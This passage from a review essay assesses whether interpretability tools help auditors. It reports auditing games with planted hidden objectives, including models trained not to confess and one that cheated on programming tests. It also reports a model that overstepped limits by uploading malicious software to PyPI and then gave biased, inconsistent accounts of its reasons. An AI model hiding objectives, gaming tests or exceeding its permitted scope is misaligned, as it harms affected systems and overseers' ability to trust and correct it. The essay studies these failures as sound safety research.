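The tools did change the predictors' estimates, sometimes for the better. In one example, Gemma had recommended a program that cannot generate text as the best choice for a chatbot. The predictor estimated the probability that Gemma would change its answer if reminded that chatbots have to reply in ordinary language. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions showed no sign that Gemma was distinguishing programs that can generate text from those that cannot, and the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

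In another example, Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch. The user had not named one, and Gemma chose "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder's output described famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor had been leaning towards the right answer before it used the autoencoder, but then wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen xQc for his fame and that changing the default would not matter.

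Karvonen and colleagues looked more closely at the natural-language autoencoder, whose outputs are the easiest to read. For 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, they checked whether any description the predictor had requested stated the cause. They found such a description for only 3 claims (0.6%). The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but didn't connect them. Vaguer hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what a predictor could work out from the conversation.

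The predictors could read activations but could not change them or the prompt, because changing the prompt would have produced the answer and changing the model's internals could have come close to doing so. This restriction makes the test fair, but it rules out steering and activation patching, which work by changing activations, so the result is not evidence against those methods. Nobody knows how high a perfect predictor could score, because some edits may have effects that are impossible to foresee without trying them. The study also covers only behaviours with causes that editing the prompt can reveal.

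### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and see whether investigators can find it. In an early version, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, and four teams of people investigated it (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, 2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden objective. This is encouraging, but four teams are too few to measure how much any particular tool helps.

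AuditBench uses AI investigators so that researchers can repeat the game. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They trained each behaviour into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, using either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or documents that described it. They then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models.

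The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded.

The tools that helped most did not look inside the model. One had a helper model write up to 100 varied document openings for the model to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. Similar tools had the model write the user's messages, which reached 53.2%, or continue a reply that someone else had started, which reached 51.6%. Without the helper to write varied prompts, the three techniques were no better than chat.

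Internal tools helped on one kind of model. When models had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. When models had learned it from demonstrations and received the same weaker training, the average changed by less than 1 point. With the stronger training against confessing, internal tools lowered success by between 3 and 4 points, whether the behaviour came from documents or demonstrations.

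Looking inside the model helped more in some individual cases. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. For one of them, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features, which pointed it towards AI governance. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two tools that used only prompts.

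Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what the investigator achieves with it the "tool-to-agent gap". One model secretly cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. Steering a model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because the steered models often produced false confessions. These figures measure the tools as used by one fairly small model, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the evidence.

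The games also use a single base model and behaviours that researchers trained in deliberately. The figures come from a rerun, after the team found that faulty training data had caused some models to write the user's next message. The fault was easy to correct, but it shows that an investigator may find side effects of training as well as the intended behaviour.

### A medical model with planted biases

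Wang and colleagues ran a game that more closely resembles making a decision about a person. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions, each with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI investigator then examined 163 of these models, with or without tools for inspecting their internals.

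The race bias was the easiest to find, followed by the gender bias and then the age bias. This order matched how often the models' written reasoning openly used each attribute. Among answers that followed the bias, the reasoning used race 79% of the time, gender 44% and age 9%.

All three internal tools that Wang and colleagues tried helped with the race bias, where investigators who could only question the model already did best. Steering towards honesty worsened the investigator's reports on the age bias, which the models rarely mentioned. An auditor would want the opposite pattern, because she most needs an internal tool when the model's written reasoning does not reveal the bias.

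### Why the results conflict

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the conflict mainly to the difference between planted and natural behaviours. Narrow training often leaves a trace that looks out of place. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for concepts that are active inside the model but absent from the conversation. Natural behaviours don't provide this clue. The parameter names that misled Gemma were visible in the prompt, and the predictor had to work out that they, rather than something else in the prompt, caused the mistake.

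This explanation is plausible, but planting alone cannot account for the difference, because the rules in Pando were also planted and most tools still failed there. Tools probably do better when the cause looks out of place. Every Pando prompt mentions the car's condition, whatever the rule, so finding a feature for condition doesn't show whether the model uses it. In AuditBench, a feature for AI regulation is a clue when it appears in answers to general questions.

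An auditor of a lending model would have reason to investigate if a feature for birthplace were active when no field on the form mentioned it. But most disputes are about which facts on the form counted against the applicant, and a list of active features does little to answer that.

Tools that read activations are also at a disadvantage when the question is about causes. If a lending model refuses an application that mentions late payments, its features for late payments and for refusal could both be active whether or not one caused the other. A gradient is more informative because it measures how the output would respond to a small change, which makes it similar to an intervention. This fits Pando's results, but intervening is not always better than reading activations. Interventions are most useful when they test a particular cause. In AuditBench, steering towards honesty changed the models'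 behaviour in a way that misled the investigator.

The remaining difference between AuditBench and Pando is how much investigators can learn by questioning the models. AuditBench let them question the models at length, so internal tools had to improve on good questions, which they usually failed to do. Pando limited the questions, which gave internal tools more room to help. However, Sheshadri and colleagues mention a game by Taylor and colleagues in which outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. That is a good reason to want internal tools, but it is not evidence that the existing ones would succeed.

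The conflict is also smaller than it appears. Karvonen and colleagues say that the kinds of tools they tested clearly helped in auditing games, but in the rerun of AuditBench such tools helped mainly with one of the four groups of models.

### Five ways to test an explanation

Uplift is only one measure of an explanation. Barez and colleagues propose testing explanations on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What a researcher checks |
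|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the parts that score as important have large effects when someone changes them |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation covers |
| Stability | Whether the explanation survives a new random starting point, different settings or a rewording of the input |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it |
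| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand the explanation and use it |

They give formulas for each. Necessity, for example, is the share of a behaviour that disappears when a researcher disables the part:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the part disabled ÷ normal performance)

In the loan network, h2 is necessary for refusing Ana, because forcing it to zero gets her the loan. It plays no part in refusing Ben, whose score stays at 0 after the same change. An auditor who tested only Ben would wrongly conclude that h2 did not matter, so the result depends on which cases she includes.

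Their formula for usefulness to people is the same comparison as uplift:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Pando and the prompt-edit study make this comparison using AI models instead of people. Pando also tests faithfulness by comparing attribution scores with the fields that affect the answer. None of the experiments tests whether particular internal parts are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, which is what most mechanistic research tries to establish. A circuit could pass that test and still give an investigator no uplift, for example because it is too long to read.

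Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas might suit some purposes better, that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary, and that testing all five dimensions takes a lot of resources. A method may also do well on one task and badly on another. They still recommend reporting all five results, so that researchers cannot publish only the favorable ones.

### Predicting with a mechanism and with a tool's output

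In Buijsman's terms, a deeper explanation answers more "what if" questions, and there are good reasons to expect mechanistic explanations to be deep. These experiments do not refute that, because no tool gave the investigators a complete mechanism. They got lists of features, descriptions of activations or oversized graphs, and had to work out the rest themselves. An investigator with a Pando model's complete rule could predict at least 95% of its answers, just as someone with the loan network's formulas can predict every score.

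The results do count against the more practical claim that today's mechanistic tools help people or AI agents predict what a model will do. On the "what if" questions in these two experiments, tools that read features or traced circuits did not reliably improve predictions, while attribution improved them slightly. Developers can also find out what a model would do with a different input by running it on that input. Karvonen and colleagues spent only $1 or $2 on a typical investigation, including 10 to 15 edits to the prompt.

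Defenders of the tools often reply that the tools are meant to suggest possibilities nobody would have thought to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because someone had translated prompts in its training data into English but left the replies in the original language. The researchers described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 out of 10 attempts. This suggests that the autoencoder may not have been needed to think of these causes, but there were only four cases, and the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions.

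Knowing a model's mechanism should help most with questions that nobody can answer by editing the input. An engineer may want to know what else will change if she removes the penalty for late payments, or whether a model contains something like the hidden unit that rewards applicants with more than 12 late payments. Neither Pando nor the prompt-edit study tests whether investigators can predict the effect of changing an internal part or find a fault that appears only in rare cases.

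## Studies of people and records of use

Researchers have to study people to find out whether a mechanistic explanation would help a bank's developers and auditors work better. An AI investigator can repeat a test hundreds of times, but its score does not measure this. Most studies of people so far concern attributions and other simple explanations, which have sometimes misled even the experts who used them.

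### The record on simpler explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) and tested it on people in three experiments. For the best known, they deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, using 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning looked at ten of its classifications, two of them wrong, and then at the same pictures with LIME's explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked twice without explanations, so some of this large improvement may have come from the second look.

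The other two experiments used crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning. In one, workers chose between two classifiers that distinguished texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The worse classifier scored higher on the standard test (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Workers who saw explanations were good at picking the better one. In the other experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by deleting irrelevant words in three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in total.

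Professionals did worse with less obvious faults. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP, a popular attribution method. Others used a generalised additive model (GAM), which is simple enough to read because it adds up one curve for each input field. The researchers had tampered with the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. Only 4 of the 11 noticed. On average, participants found 2.5 of six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote of the jump at 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

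Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts relabelled so that the least important fields appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but few voiced any suspicion, and they were about as willing to deploy the model. Participants who had the GAM read their charts more accurately than those who had SHAP. This gives some support to Rudin's advice to build readable models, although the GAM's users also over-trusted their tool. According to Kaur (2024), several studies of practitioners and lay users have found similar misuse.

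### Non-experts looking inside a language model

Circuits and internal features are harder to read than a bar chart of input fields. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested a browser tool that lets non-experts use two internal methods on a language model with 70 billion parameters. One method, the logit lens, displays each layer's activity as words. The other, activation patching, copies activity from one run of the model into another. A user might enter one unfinished sentence about which city the Eiffel Tower is in and another about the Colosseum, then drag one cell from the first sentence's grid of words onto the second's. If the model now completes the second sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied activity was enough to change the answer.

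The researchers recruited people with no formal background in AI and randomly assigned them to use either PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, a widely used teaching tool that shows how a transformer's components fit together. They analysed results from 61 participants, who answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text and rated their own understanding of the same topics.

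| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Share of answers correct | 57% | 67% |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| People who complained of jargon or missing background | 10% | 45% |

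The difference in correct answers is inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 fewer for the PatchLens group to 0.34 more. PatchLens may have taught people less than Transformer Explainer, and is unlikely to have taught them much more. One question relied on the word "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial did not teach, but excluding that question only narrowed the gap to 0.91. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in AI at the start, and nobody took the test beforehand, so the scores do not measure how much anyone learned.

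PatchLens users rated their understanding slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did, although they got fewer answers right. When Lincroft and colleagues put ratings and scores on one scale, PatchLens users overrated themselves by about 5 percentage points and Transformer Explainer users underrated themselves by about 10. The comparison is rough, since a rating of 3 out of 5 does not really mean "half right", and 15 people gave the same rating for every topic. But the result gives some reason to worry that handling a model's internals makes people feel they understand more than they do.

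PatchLens did get people to experiment, and they found it less demanding. Its users mostly struggled with the controls, while the other group struggled with the material. This suggests untrained people can carry out an intervention if the tool is good enough. Drawing a conclusion from it is harder. In an earlier workshop, Lincroft and colleagues had 13 philosophy graduate students use the logit lens. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting, but one of them was still "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about the model's general behaviour.

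The questions in the main study were about language models in general, not about why a model gave a particular answer, so even if PatchLens had done better, that would not have shown that its users could predict or correct anything. Lincroft and colleagues also cite conflicting evidence on whether lessons about how models work change what people do with them. Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson did not stop people from following ChatGPT's wrong recommendations and led them to ignore more of its correct ones. Clerc and colleagues found that a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a model's answers.

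### Experts, and substitutes for them

A few recent studies come closer to professional use. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to a system for searching medical texts. Five medical experts read descriptions of internal features and judged whether particular passages would activate them. The experts' averaged judgements were right for 27 of 30 passages, and in all three errors they judged that an active feature would be inactive. This is good evidence that doctors can understand such descriptions. However, the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the typical feature may be less clear. The experts also did not have to identify which features had affected a search result, a task in which feature descriptions did not help the AI investigators in Pando.

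*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests language models' explanations of their own behavior. Participants predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion the model went on to apply. It helped less when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation did not mention, and persuasive but irrelevant explanations could distract people. These explanations are not mechanistic, but a description of a circuit could mislead people in the same ways.

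Other researchers use substitutes to avoid the cost of human studies. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), one AI model describes an internal feature and another tries to pick that description out of five. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares features with existing human labels for images, and checks the matches on pairs of images that differ in only one attribute. Both methods are sensible ways to discard bad features, but neither establishes that the remaining features would help a radiologist make fewer mistakes.

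No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether developers, auditors or domain experts do their jobs better when given a mechanistic explanation of a real decision about a person. The closest is probably the auditing game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, but researchers had planted that objective.

### Four tasks that would measure a benefit

Barez and colleagues propose four tasks to test whether an explanation helps people. The table applies them to the loan network, including the version with a third hidden unit that favors applicants with more than 12 late payments.

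| Task | What participants do | What researchers measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict | Say what the model will do with new inputs | Accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it | Would Ben get the loan with an income of 5? |
| Diagnose | Find the cause of an error | Accuracy and time taken | Why did someone with 13 late payments get a loan? |
| Repair | Propose a fix | Share of errors fixed with the explanation minus the share without it | Which unit should the bank remove? |
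| Agree | Write their own explanations of the same evidence | How well they match each other's and a machine's | Do two auditors both say that h2 counts late payments after the first? |

For agreement, Barez and colleagues suggest Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two auditors each decide that 10 of a network's 100 features concern birthplace, and they agree about 90 of the 100. If each had picked 10 features at random, they would have agreed about 82 on average. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44, which is only moderate. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, since both auditors could have relied on the same misleading description.

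The tasks test different abilities. Someone could predict refusals well from the explanation "late payments count against you" without knowing which unit to change. Hufe and colleagues, by contrast, repaired CLIP successfully with only a shallow explanation.

Barez and colleagues designed the tasks to compare people who have an explanation with people who have none. That would be too easy a test of what mechanisms add, because an attribution might help just as much. A fairer experiment would give one group of auditors a circuit and another an attribution, and give both the same amount of time to test the model. It would be expensive, and it would have to account for what the participants already know, because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may confuse a loan officer, or vice versa.

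### What an AI company reports

Records of use differ from studies as evidence because they come from people with real decisions to make about a model. The most detailed recent ones are from Anthropic, which assesses its models' "alignment", roughly whether they act as their developers and users intend. A model might behave well in such an assessment only because it detects that it is being tested. Similarly, a language model that assesses loan applications could treat applicants fairly only when an application looked as if it came from an auditor.

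Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the company checked whether the model wrote that it was in a test, and also looked for signs of that recognition in the model's internal activity. The company then suppressed that activity to see whether the model's behaviour changed. This is a good use of internal access, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The method needs care, though, because suppressing internal activity can have side effects that look like a change of attitude.

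The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, also reports both interpretability analyses and behavioural tests. In the tests, Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to the card, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Anthropic's release announcement called the model's level of misaligned behaviour low.

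In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic first attributed the attacks to the models' belief that everything they could reach was part of a simulation, because they had written this in their reasoning. In September, it withdrew that explanation in a longer assessment that included several kinds of evidence about Mythos 5.

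| Evidence | What Anthropic found |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The model repeatedly called its environment a simulation, but sometimes noted that its next step would work either way |
| Reruns with edited evidence | Clearer signs of the real internet made little difference to its actions until they became unambiguous |
| Separate copies of the model, each shown one result out of context | They were much more likely to take the result as a sign of a real system |
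| Follow-up questions | Its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see them |
| Internal activity | This "weakly suggested" that some of its statements did not match its internal state, or were more confident than that state |

Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. The internal evidence fits this, but the company calls that evidence weak, and the reruns and separate copies would support much the same conclusion without it. The episode is a strong argument against relying on a model's own account of its reasons. It gives much less support for examining a model's internals, because most of the evidence that corrected the mistake came from changing what the model saw.

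It also shows that an assessment can miss a problem even when it uses both kinds of evidence. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Internal tools can't make up for the failure to examine a model in the relevant situation.

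Reports like these show that a laboratory used internal evidence and what it concluded. They don't show how much the evidence helped, because no second team assessed the same incident without it. Anthropic also chose which analyses to publish and subjectively rated how worrying the results were, but it did publish findings that embarrassed it. Outsiders can check its reading of what the model wrote against the Mythos 5 transcript, which it released, but they would need access to the model to check the internal analyses. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models and will have access to transcripts and employees for at least eight weeks.

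### Letting outsiders check the evidence

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that the field needs a standard way to check its findings before anyone relies on them in medicine or finance. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a network. A bank that had read only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it. A third paper later found that both were partly right and that their methods made their results impossible to compare.

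Small choices can produce such conflicts. In activation patching, the result can depend on which second prompt the researcher picks and on whether she measures the change in an answer's probability or in the raw score behind it. The choice of measure may reverse the ranking of the model's important parts.

The June 2026 paper proposes a public platform where researchers would at any time post replications, failed attempts and criticisms, including results too small for a paper. Experts would gradually turn lessons from these posts into guidelines, such as testing every method on random networks and reporting the cases where it failed. Another system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that an auditor could see which claims were in doubt if an experiment or assumption failed. Biology and medicine have comparable standards for reporting experiments and grading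 evidence.

Nobody has yet shown that this proposal would catch errors sooner than ordinary criticism does. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist could give a false sense of rigour. The proposal would also be easier to apply to models that anyone can download than to a company's private model, because outsiders could read the claims about a private model but not repeat the experiments.

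### One mechanism for several audiences

Even if the evidence were sound, someone would still have to explain it to people with different jobs. Rabiza proposes describing one mechanism at several levels of detail. He cites Ribeiro and colleagues as evidence that experts can handle complex explanations while laypeople prefer a few weighted input fields. Their experiments do not support this, because the graduate students and crowd workers all saw simple explanations, and nobody compared those with complex ones.

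The loan network shows the problem with this idea. A developer could get the formula for h2, an auditor could read that it penalises late payments after the first, and an applicant could read that late payments count against her. The applicant's version is easy to understand, but it is wrong about anyone with a single late payment. Ana would also have got the same statement from an attribution. Once a mechanistic explanation is simple enough for most applicants, it may contain only what a less demanding method could have supplied. The applicant would benefit only indirectly, if someone had used the mechanism to check that the simple statement was true.

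Rabiza also points to the "knob" in the work of Bricken and colleagues, who could get a coarser or finer view of a language model by changing the number of features in the autoencoder. But a coarse set of features does not necessarily summarize a fine one. Leask and colleagues found that a smaller autoencoder can miss features that a larger one picks up, so an executive with the coarse view might never learn of something that worried the developer.

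Audiences differ in the kind of detail they need as well as how much they can take. A doctor who cannot follow a circuit diagram may want more detail than an engineer about which symptoms a feature responds to. PatchLens users complained much less about jargon when they could read internal activity as ordinary words, which is somewhat encouraging. A proper test would describe one mechanism at two levels, show both versions to developers and to loan officers, and measure which version helped each group with the four tasks.

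### The risk of false confidence

An explanation can leave people worse off if it makes them more confident without making them more accurate. Kaur and colleagues found this problem among data scientists using charts of input fields. Mechanistic explanations may make it worse, because a circuit looks more authoritative than a bar chart and fewer people can tell when it is wrong.

A circuit explanation may also be wrong where it matters most, when the model makes mistakes. Zhang, Geng and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, examined several circuits for naming who receives something in GPT-2 small, an early language model. With the rest of the network held at its average activity, the circuits matched the full model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

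An engineer who found h1 and h2 in the loan network but missed the third hidden unit would be in the same position. Her explanation would give the right score for nearly every applicant but the wrong one for the applicant with 13 late payments. If the bank asked her why that person got a loan, she might trust her explanation because of its record and look for a typing error. Zhang and colleagues therefore want researchers to report separately how well a circuit matches a model's successes and its failures.

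Researchers could test the people who use mechanistic explanations as well as the circuits. Kaur and colleagues learned a lot by rearranging the labels on a chart and seeing who objected. Nobody seems to have run a similar test with a mechanistic explanation. Researchers could give some auditors a circuit with its labels swapped, or one taken from a random network, and count how many still approved the model.
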